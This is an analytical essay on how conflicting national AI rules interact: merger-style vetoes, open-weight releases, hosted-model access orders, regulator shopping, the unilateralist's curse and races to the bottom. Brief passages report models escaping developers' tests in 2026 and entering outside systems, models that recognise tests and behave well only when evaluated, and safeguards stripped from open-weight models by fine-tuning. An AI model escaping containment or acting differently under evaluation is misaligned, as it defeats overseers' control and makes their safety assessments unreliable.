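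If the June order had come a few months later, Anthropic could have faced contradictory demands from the United States and the European Union. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. The American order forbade Anthropic, under threat of criminal penalties, to give any foreign national access without a licence. The British reinsurers in the 1993 Supreme Court case could have obeyed both countries' laws, but Anthropic could not have obeyed both the order and such a demand unless the US government granted a licence or the Commission agreed to wait.

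## Whose decision takes effect when governments disagree

When governments reach different decisions about the same company, whose decision takes effect depends mainly on whether the outcome can differ by country and whether the harm stays in the country that allowed it. Microsoft could sell different versions of Windows in South Korea and the United States, and a bad version would mostly hurt the people who used it. GE and Honeywell, however, could not merge in the United States and stay separate in Europe.

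The table applies both questions to five kinds of decision. A hosted model is one people use over the internet while its weights stay on servers the developer or its cloud provider controls.

| | Can the outcome differ by country? | Does the harm stay in the country that allowed it? | Whose decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide merger | Rarely | No | The strictest authority's |
| Product feature | Yes | Mostly | Each authority's, at home |
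| Training and internal use | Only if the developer moves the work | Not always | Mainly that of the state where the work happens |
| Published weights | No | No | The most permissive authority's |
| Hosted model | Partly | Some harms do, cyberattacks do not | The home state's worldwide, a host state's only at home |

### Worldwide mergers

Merging companies need approval from every authority whose market they need, so one refusal ends the deal. The EU's refusal was enough to stop GE from buying Honeywell. One authority's remedies can also take effect abroad, as when the European Commission made Boeing give up its exclusive contracts with three American airlines.

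The strictest authority prevails only if the companies depend on its market. If a small country objects, the companies may stop selling there. Companies can also sometimes divide a deal that looks indivisible, as Microsoft did when it satisfied the UK by giving Ubisoft the streaming rights to Activision's games outside the European Economic Area.

This rule can block many harmless mergers even if each authority is fairly careful. Suppose four authorities review a harmless merger, and each wrongly blocks 10% of such mergers. If they decide independently, the chance that all four approve is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the merger fails about 34% of the time. With eight authorities, it would fail about 57% of the time.

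The same rule is very good at stopping harmful mergers, because a harmful merger goes ahead only if every authority misses the problem. If each authority wrongly clears 20% of harmful mergers, all four do so about once in 600 cases. (The 10% and 20% are only illustrations. Nobody knows the true error rates.)

### Product features

A company can usually change a feature in one country without changing it elsewhere. Microsoft did this with its media player, and X limited Grok's images of people in revealing clothes only where such images are illegal. A developer can also keep a product out of one market, as some have done in the EU. Each government's decision can then take effect in its own country, and if one government makes a mistake, it mostly affects that country's residents.

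A government's decision can affect people in other countries. Sometimes a company finds it cheaper to offer one version of its product than several, so a strict country's rule reaches people whose governments never asked for it. For example, OpenAI offered its objection form across Europe after the Italian order. Decisions can also have effects abroad when the victim and the user live in different countries, as can happen with fake nude images.

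### Training and internal use

The government of the country where a data centre is located can inspect it, demand records or cut off its power. Other governments may object to what a developer trains there, but they cannot shut the data centre down. The same applies when a developer's staff use an unreleased model.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can claim authority over data centres on its territory and over those its companies run abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Malaysia is therefore subject to both American and Malaysian regulation. Such operators could keep records of how AI developers use the computers and check whether developers keep their promises. The review cites an estimate that the United States has about 54% of the world's computing capacity. American authorities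 can therefore regulate more than half of it directly, and some of the rest through American operators.

Effects-based jurisdiction would in theory let the EU rule on a training run in Texas, much as Learned Hand applied US antitrust law to a Swiss cartel, but the EU needs leverage over the developer, usually its European sales. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis that reads the AI Act as covering internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has properly worked out how those duties would apply when a developer runs the model.

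The harm from tests can cross borders too. The models that escaped OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in the summer of 2026 entered other organisations' systems, and how they got in did not depend on where those organisations were. A country can therefore be harmed by tests it had no power to supervise. If a developer can choose among four countries for its training, strict rules in three of them give no protection when it trains in the fourth.

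### Published weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights in one country, people everywhere can download them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that the developer then cannot centrally monitor how people use the model or retract it. Researchers are trying to hide identifying marks in models so that they can trace copies, but the marks are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the weights, and tracing a copy would not let the developer retract it.

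People who alter these models often want to remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned, or further trained, thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A model may pass through developers in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

A government that objects to the publication of a model's weights can still forbid its own companies to offer the model and its own ministries to use it. These bans help if the danger is that the model gives its users bad medical advice, but they don't stop someone in another country from using it to attack the objecting country's hospitals.

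If a developer will publish a model's weights once any one authority allows it, the most permissive authority prevails. Suppose the weights are dangerous and each of four authorities, deciding independently, has a 20% chance of wrongly allowing their release. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so the release happens 59% of the time. With eight authorities, it happens 83% of the time.

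The example optimistically assumes that all four authorities review the release and can stop it. If one of them cannot, and a developer in that country wants to publish, the release is certain. The United States may be in this position unless it finds another power to use, because its scheme for testing models before release is voluntary. However, the calculation applies only to the few countries with developers that could publish a model close to the frontier, and to any others to which such a developer could move.

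Strict decisions on closed models also achieve less when other governments let developers publish comparable open-weight models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and the gap has been shrinking. A government that keeps a dangerous model off the market may therefore gain only months before someone publishes an equivalent. That delay can still be useful, for example if software companies use it to fix security weaknesses.

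*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments should control the computers on which models run rather than concentrate on the weights, noting that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from some closed models as well. This would restore some of territory's importance, since every large data centre is in some country, but it would help most against large operations. Ansari notes that cloud companies' checks don't apply to a model running on someone's own laptop, and smaller models are becoming more capable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that no single kind of control deals with every threat.

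### The unilateralist's curse

Published weights are an example of a more general problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each acts if she thinks the action would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that her optimism is a mistake. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, as many other settlers could have done. He reportedly thought they could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

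In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the formula behind the 59%. Suppose the action has a value of −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of making the mistake, and the chance that at least one of four people makes it is about 50%.

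Bostrom and colleagues stress that the curse can arise without selfishness or bias, but governments often have both. A country whose developers gain customers and influence by publishing weights will probably overestimate the benefits, so its *p* should be higher than a neutral judge's.

The strictest-prevails rule for mergers creates the same problem in reverse, because one government can block a merger that the others would allow. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and compare it to the veto in the UN Security Council, where any one of five countries can stop what the other four want.

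Obeying national law does not solve the problem when an action has effects across borders, because the country that judges the action most favourably is the most likely to permit it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved could share their evidence, vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. They calculate how much stronger for an example in which the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever she estimates the action's value to be above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1.

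A regulator could apply the idea without the numbers by refusing to approve a release that looks only slightly beneficial when three other countries could also allow it. But this solves the problem only if the other countries are equally cautious, and a government that wants to attract developers has a reason to be less cautious.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to so much deference. Much progress came from people who acted against the judgment of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret files about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. The objection has some force for AI too, since researchers and small companies depend on published model weights, and a group of cautious governments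 would prevent some useful releases.

### When authorities make the same mistakes

Both worked examples unrealistically assume that the authorities decide independently. Real authorities read the same documents from the same company and may use the same tests, so they will often be wrong about the same proposals. The table compares four independent authorities with four that always reach the same decision. Each authority wrongly refuses 10% of harmless proposals and wrongly clears 20% of dangerous ones.

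| | Four independent authorities | Four that always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless merger fails | 34% | 10% |
| Harmful merger goes ahead | 0.2% | 20% |
| Harmless weights stay unpublished | 0.01% | 10% |
| Dangerous weights come out | 59% | 20% |

Real authorities fall between the two columns. If all four adopt a common assessment half the time and decide separately the other half, the harmless merger fails 22% of the time and the dangerous weights are released 40% of the time.

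The outcome can also be worse than if the governments' mistakes were independent. If governments make mistakes on different cases, for example because each one favours its own developers, there may be no proposal that two of them get wrong. The harmless merger could then fail up to 40% of the time, and the dangerous weights could be released up to 80% of the time.

Agreement among authorities removes the chance that one will notice what the others missed. This matters particularly for AI tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests may fail to reveal dangerous abilities. If four authorities run the same test, a model that behaves well only during testing will pass all four times. For published weights, a common assessment is still better than four separate ones, which would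 give a dangerous model four chances to be approved. Independent reviews are much more valuable for mergers, where every authority must agree.

### Hosted models

A developer can limit a hosted model by country and can withdraw it everywhere, which puts it somewhere between a product feature and published weights. Several states usually have some claim over a hosted model. Ansari points out that the user, the headquarters of the company running the model, the chip supplier and the data centre may each be in a different country.

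Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is running and found that fifteen already exist in some commercial form. A single government could make good use of seven of them. It could require companies to:

- record how much each customer uses
- identify customers
- license access
- filter the model's answers
- process requests only in certain countries
- cap usage
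- cut off a customer or a model

These powers bind only companies that operate or sell in the country, and Ansari calls such regulation "broad but territorially bounded". None of the twenty methods is rated adequate against a state that runs a model on its own servers. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, based largely on what four large providers say about their own products. A second person checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. This is enough evidence to show that the tools exist, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would work under pressure.

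It is also easier to control where a computer processes a request than to know who sent it, which is why the US order of June 2026 limiting foreign nationals' access affected everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud business had to cut off "all users in all regions".

The government first relaxed the rule in a letter of 26 June, which exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This avoided the problem, because Anthropic then had to check only which organisation a customer belonged to. Developers can also sort customers by ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars companies controlled by owners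 in countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. But users can get around such limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that Chinese developers used Claude on a large scale although Anthropic does not sell it in China.

A developer's home state can therefore cut off access to a hosted model worldwide, while a host state can cut it off only for its own residents. It is still unclear whether the Commerce Department had the legal authority to do this, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress is considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access to cloud software. If a court ruled against the department, the US government might have to rely on persuasion to make a refusal take effect until the bill passed.

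A host state's ban works well when the harm comes from using the model within that state. If France thinks that a chatbot misuses French people's data, it can block the chatbot and largely solve the problem. But if France worries that criminals will use the chatbot to break into French hospitals, blocking it achieves little, because criminals abroad can still use it. The ban could even make the hospitals less safe by taking a useful tool from the people who defend them. France would do better to persuade the developer to strengthen the safeguards for everyone. The United States achieved this with Fable, but a smaller country may not have enough influence.

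Governments can correct their mistakes about hosted models, which is a large advantage over published weights. Fable was back within three weeks, and a developer that finds a danger after release can switch the model off. Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder for reversible actions, although people may waste effort undoing each other's decisions.

### What the antitrust comparison gets right and where it breaks

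Antitrust is a good guide to how these conflicts arise. Authorities in several countries can lawfully judge the same company, and they often disagree because they ask different questions or require different amounts of proof. Antitrust is also a fair guide to how companies respond when they have to keep selling in the countries that object. They change the deal or product to satisfy the strictest authority, or make a separate version for it. A home state's order to shut down a hosted model resembles a merger ban, since one government's refusal affects everyone.

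The comparison with mergers fails for published weights. Companies usually have to report a large merger and wait for approval, while a developer can often publish weights without asking anyone. A completed merger can also be undone with some difficulty, as when Illumina had to separate from Grail, but no authority could make everyone who had downloaded a model delete it.

A single lenient authority also matters less in merger control. If three of four antitrust authorities want to stop a merger, they can do so without the fourth, whereas the fourth government can allow the publication of weights that the other three oppose. If three of the four authorities in the earlier example agreed to assess every release together and always reached the same decision, the chance that dangerous weights come out would fall from 59% to 36%, because only two independent judgments would remain. But if the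 fourth government did not review releases at all, and a developer there wanted to publish, the agreement between the other three would not prevent the release.

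## How developers choose their regulator and how governments compete

A developer has five main ways to get more lenient rules. It can choose which authority supervises it, move the company, keep a product out of a strict country, train its models elsewhere, or threaten to leave unless the rules change. Companies have tried all five, though seldom to escape rules on AI safety.

### Choosing a lead authority

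Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads on that company's cases and decides on behalf of the other national authorities. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all chose Ireland. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin in 2023, after Italy had blocked ChatGPT, and in February 2024 it made its Irish company responsible for Europeans' data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been its lead authority since then.

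Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that Ireland presented itself as a country with low taxes and light regulation. As technology companies hired more people there, the Irish government had more reason to please the companies, while much of the harm from weak enforcement fell on people in other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives. In an article for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold go further and say that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator.

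Ireland's data protection authority has a mixed record. It has imposed the largest fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. But it had not wanted to fine Meta in that case, and did so because the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, ordered it to. In 2021 the board had also made it raise a proposed fine on WhatsApp from at most €50 million to €225 million. A company that chooses a lenient lead authority therefore gets a slower and milder investigation, but the other authorities can still object to the result. On AI, the Irish authority persuaded Meta in 2024 to pause training on Europeans' posts, and took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

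Developers of the most advanced models cannot choose a national regulator under the AI Act, because only the European Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on these models have more choice. Each member state must provide a regulatory sandbox, where companies test a new product under an authority's supervision before selling it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently and that companies could pick the most convenient one. The gains would be modest, since a sandbox cannot relax the rules or guarantee that a product complies with them.

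### Moving the company

The best-documented relocation of an AI company is that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding by itself. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it was not a frontier developer.

Manus had more trouble with American rules than with Chinese ones. The United States largely bars American investors from China's AI sector, and the Treasury was looking into an investment in Manus by the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. US export controls also kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. In July 2025 Manus moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore (Gordon, 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). It kept only about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China (宋, 2026, *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, on the Chinese news site Huxiu). In December Meta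 announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and would close Manus's remaining operations in China.

China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, which Meta had already completed, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Officials pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March the government barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the published order as a single line.

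Manus's former investors, including Tencent, bought the company back for $2 billion, and it became independent again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Undoing the deal had looked difficult because Manus's staff had joined Meta and the investors had been paid. Singapore's government saw no breach of its own law. By October Manus was competing in China again, according to Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026). 宋 thinks Manus had missed its best chance, because the large developers had meanwhile built agents into their own products.

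China could do this because, even after the company moved to Singapore, its founders were within China's borders and several of its main shareholders were Chinese. Gordon adds that moving to Singapore did not save TikTok from an American ban or get the fashion company Shein listed on the New York Stock Exchange. He expects some Chinese founders to respond by setting up abroad from the beginning, when Beijing has less leverage over them. Beijing was also considering a rule that would require Chinese AI companies to get approval before taking American investment.

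### Withholding products and threatening to leave

In June 2024 Apple said it would not offer its new AI features in the EU that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. A month later Meta withheld its next Llama model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's AI assistant arrived in Europe in March 2025, about nine months late and with fewer functions than in the United States. Apple's features reached European iPhones in April 2025.

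Apple and Meta were worried mainly about competition and privacy laws. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital regulation, treat such delays and OpenAI's 2024 withdrawal from China as early signs of a fragmented market. A company that withholds a product gives up sales rather than moving to a more lenient regulator, but it puts pressure on the strict government, whose citizens see other people using something they cannot have. Lancieri and colleagues interpret Apple's and Meta's decisions partly as lobbying.

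A company can threaten to leave without the expense of moving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Two days later he said that it had no plans to leave, and its Dublin office opened that September. The rules on general-purpose models did become lighter before the Act passed, but pressure from the French, German and Italian governments, which wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral, probably mattered more than Altman's remark.

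OpenAI also warned in 2024 that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and companies out of the state. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not help. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies, which had cited the innovation race.

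### Training a model elsewhere

Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use". The service was available in Europe, but European copyright law did not cover copying that took place in America. Google won its case in the US courts and avoided liability in the EU for the scanning.

Where an AI model is trained can also affect whether a country's copyright law applies. The photo agency Getty Images sued the British developer Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures. Getty dropped that part of its case during the trial in 2025 because it could not show that any training took place in the UK. The judge also rejected the argument that the finished model was itself an illegal copy, though she allowed Getty to appeal. Nobody showed that Stability chose the training location to avoid British law, but the choice had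 much the same effect.

The AI Act is meant to close this gap. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to its preamble, this applies wherever the training takes place. Lancieri and colleagues still consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, because copyright law normally applies only within a jurisdiction's own territory. Until a court settles the question, developers have a reason to train outside Europe.

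Chip controls have produced a clearer case. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, have reportedly trained models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they can use Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. The companies and most of their staff stayed in China.

### The game between companies and governments

Lancieri and colleagues describe these moves as a game with three steps. It is a way of sorting cases and has no equations.

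1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology at home.
2. Each company decides whether to comply or evade. By evasion Lancieri and colleagues mean moving an activity to a more lenient country while still hoping to serve customers in the strict one, which is often legal. If both options cost too much, the company leaves the market.
3. The government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad.

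A company has less reason to move if it expects the government to extend its law to companies abroad. A US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US companies to produce data wherever they store it. Effects-based jurisdiction, which applies a country's antitrust law to foreign conduct that affects its market, closed a similar gap for cartels that met abroad.

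The game between governments and companies can end in no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving. Evasion is easiest for digital services because they can't be stopped at customs. Lancieri and colleagues still call evasion "relatively rare", partly because companies know how governments can respond.

Adding other governments changes the game in two ways. A company can now reward a lenient country with jobs and investment, as in Ireland, and so help create the lenient rules it wants. Governments also begin to use regulation to favour their own industries. If several of them extend their laws abroad, a company faces conflicting rules that it cannot escape by moving. It then has to study every set of rules, make different versions of its product, and give up some of the savings of operating on a large scale. How this ends depends on how far the governments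 disagree and how much companies need that scale:

| Outcome | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local systems | Governments tolerate some evasion, and companies can adapt their products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Governments find the differences too costly and agree on common rules | Merger review |
| One country's rules spread | Companies apply a strict country's rules everywhere, and other governments do not mind | USB-C chargers |
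| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Online content laws |

In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues predicted that AI regulation would be mostly fragmented, with occasional cooperation among allies. They think governments consider leadership in AI too important to accept another country's rules. The American order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026 fits this prediction well, but it is hard to test because almost any mixture of conflict and cooperation would be consistent with it.

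### When it pays to comply

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to comply with the AI Act, break its rules or leave the EU. Its worldwide turnover is $60 billion a year, and it makes a profit of $4.5 billion in the EU. The highest fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.8 billion. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Commission will punish a violation, the expected fine is half the maximum, or $0.9 billion.

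If the Commission would also remove the model from the market, the developer could lose a year's EU profit as well. The expected loss is then 0.5 × ($1.8 billion + $4.5 billion), or $3.15 billion. The table shows the developer's expected EU profit, in billions of dollars, for each choice:

| | Only a fine at stake | Fine and EU market at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, at a cost of $0.5 billion | 4.0 | 4.0 |
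| Comply, at a cost of $2 billion | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Break the rule and stay | 3.6 | 1.35 |
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 |

If the rule costs $0.5 billion to follow, the developer complies whether it faces only a fine or could also lose the market. If the rule costs $2 billion, the developer complies only when it could lose the market as well as be fined.

The threat of losing market access can also make up for weak enforcement. If the developer risks only a fine, it needs to expect at least a 56% chance of punishment to comply with a rule that costs $1 billion. If it could also lose access to the market, a 16% chance is enough. This matters for an authority as small as the AI Office, which can investigate only a few cases at a time.

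Leaving is never the developer's best option in these cases. Even when it could lose the whole market, it expects to earn more by breaking the rule until it is caught. Leaving would be best only if complying cost more than $4.5 billion and the chance of punishment were above 71%. This is a reason to doubt threats to leave, like Altman's, unless a rule is extremely expensive to follow.

Moving the headquarters to Singapore would not change these numbers, because the duty comes from selling in the EU and the fine depends on worldwide turnover. The developer could escape the duty only by stopping sales in the EU.

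The example is simplified. The Commission rarely imposes the maximum fine and would probably ask a developer to fix a problem before removing its model from the market, but a developer could lose access to it for longer than a year. Complying may also cost far more than the paperwork, since a safety test that delays a model in Europe may delay it everywhere if the developer does not want to launch it twice.

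### The race to the bottom

Governments may loosen their rules to attract or keep companies. If each does so in response to the others, they can all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted, which is called a race to the bottom. Suppose two countries would both rather have strict AI rules everywhere than lax rules everywhere. Each may still prefer to be the only lax one, because developers would move there. Each also fears being the only strict one, so both choose lax rules.

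Several decisions since 2025 look like this kind of competition. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to remove rules that might hold back American leadership in AI. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President Vance said too many rules could destroy the AI industry just as it was getting started. The same week, the European Commission announced it would drop a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For most of these systems, the rules would take effect by December 2027 at the latest instead of August 2026. The European Parliament and the member states accepted a delay.

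The EU also had reasons of its own. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, as the Commission said, and European companies had complained about the cost of the Act well before Trump took office. A 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission's president had requested, had already called the GDPR and the AI Act too complex. The EU also kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, although these fall mostly on American developers. If it had only been competing for developers, it would probably have delayed that date first.

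### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. California's market was too large for carmakers to ignore, so they built cleaner cars. Other states then adopted its limits, since carmakers already knew how to meet them.

New York used California's 2025 law on frontier AI models as a template, and weakened some of its own proposed rules in doing so. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that it follow California's law much more closely, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

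A higher level of government can also stop strict rules from spreading. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have survived so far, but Congress voted in 2025 to cancel the federal permissions behind several of California's limits on car emissions.

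The Brussels effect occurs when EU rules spread beyond the EU because companies apply them worldwide. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term, thinks this happens when the market is large, the regulator is capable and strict, customers cannot easily move away, and companies find it impractical to make separate versions. For example, the EU required a common charging port, and Apple switched iPhones to USB-C everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues note that no other government cared much about the old port.

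Frontier models partly fit Bradford's conditions. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model for dangerous abilities because of EU rules, users elsewhere benefit too. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers such tests. But several had promised similar tests before the code existed, so it is hard to know how much the EU changed.

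Rules on what users see are much easier to apply in only one place, as X did with Grok's images, OpenAI with its objection form and Facebook with its privacy terms. The Brussels effect is therefore most likely for rules on how developers build and test a model.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

A government that wants to seem responsible without driving developers away may regulate only the companies that adapt a model for hospitals, banks or schools. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make the final product less safe. In the paper's model, a developer brings a general-purpose AI model to some level of safety, and another company, the adapter, then raises that level for its own use. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

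In the simplest version of the model, each company receives an amount equal to the final level of safety. The developer pays *x*² to reach level *x*, and the adapter pays *y*² to add *y*. Without regulation, each does best by contributing 0.5, because any further increase would cost it more than it earns. The final level is 1.0, and each company makes 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a government requires the adapter's product to reach at least 0.9, a little below what the companies achieve anyway. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the law will force the adapter to make up the difference. The adapter does so because it still makes a small profit. The developer earns more than before, and safety falls:

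| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| At least 0.9 for the adapter's product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| At least 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the final product | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With minimum safety levels for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than without regulation. Each would like the other to spend more on safety but cannot rely on it, and the rule requires both to do so. In this example, a strict rule for the adapter alone also raises safety. A minimum of 1.2 works because it is higher than what the companies would have done anyway.

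The example gives each company half the revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the two companies bargain over the split. They find that weak rules that apply only to adapters backfire across a wide range of assumptions. The result depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. If they are not, the developer spends nothing on safety even without a rule, so a weak rule cannot reduce its spending.

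The model has only one regulator, but it applies when a host state regulates local hospitals and software companies while the developer's home state regulates nobody. The host state can avoid the problem by making its own rules strict or by imposing legal obligations on foreign developers that sell there, as the EU does.

### Whether deregulation helps a country compete

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, assumes for the sake of argument that countries are racing for AI leadership and asks whether deregulation helps them win. He calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects three claims used to support it.

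The first claim is that a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If competitors catch up that quickly, a country gives up its safety rules for an advantage that soon disappears. The second claim is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, though much of the research he cites is about environmental rules. The third claim is that deregulation makes a country more secure. He argues that it makes a country less secure by helping to spread tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons that enemies can use too.

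ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) makes the opposing case. ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others are all regulating the same few American companies. ITIF says those companies must spend money and engineers' time on compliance, while Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home and expand abroad.

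The claim about China is doubtful, because Chinese companies must register their generative AI services with the government. The Digital Markets Act, which ITIF says favours Chinese platforms, also applies to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ITIF's point about duplicated work is stronger, because a developer has to spend more to write ten different reports on the same model for ten governments than to write one good report for a single government.

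Abiri's argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders, because a country with the fastest developers still suffers if someone uses a model to attack its hospitals. His argument about short leads is weaker. A lead of a few months could be decisive if a developer used its best model to speed up work on the next one, because the gap would then grow. A government that believes this will not be reassured that the gap closed in 2024. But it would also have more reason to worry about losing control of the models, which Abiri considers the main long-term danger of racing.

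### What banks did

Statistics on regulatory arbitrage are better for banking than for AI. Houston, Lin and Ma (2011), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied money that banks from 26 countries lent to or invested in 120 countries from 1996 to 2007. They compared these flows with surveys of how strictly each country regulated its banks, and accounted for other differences such as wealth and expected growth.

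Money tended to move from strictly regulated countries to more lenient ones, whether the rules concerned what banks may do, capital requirements (which make banks fund themselves partly with their owners' money), or the strength of supervision. Houston and colleagues also examined 301 large banks and found that those from strict countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lenient ones. The typical flow grew by 2.9% a year, but that figure does not measure how much of the growth was due to regulation.

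The effect was much stronger when the receiving country had a developed economy and protected property and lenders' rights well. Lax rules alone did not attract much money. Houston and colleagues think this makes an unlimited race to the bottom less likely, though they worry that banks can undermine strict rules by moving. They also acknowledge that governments may have changed their rules because of the money coming in, rather than the reverse. They tried several methods to rule this out and got the same results.

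In *When the cat's away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell studied loans by 155 banks to 9,613 companies in 16 European countries. Banks with tighter limits on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad, and higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect. Both effects were stronger when the home authority supervised its banks poorly. Strict rules were not the only cause, since banks were also less careful abroad when new competitors could easily enter their home market. Popov (2012), in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, concludes that reducing risk in one country may simply push it into another.

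Takeovers followed a similar pattern. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border deals and found that banks tended to buy banks in countries with looser rules than their own. But Karolyi does not think all regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern, since a well-regulated bank may improve a badly regulated one by taking it over.

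### Whether AI developers move

No leading frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters abroad to escape AI rules. Manus moved because of American limits on investment and chips, and it ended up back under Chinese control. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways to stay outside the AI Act while obeying its wording, such as keeping a model at a distance from the EU market. The paper found little documentation of companies doing so, though the Act was still new at the time.

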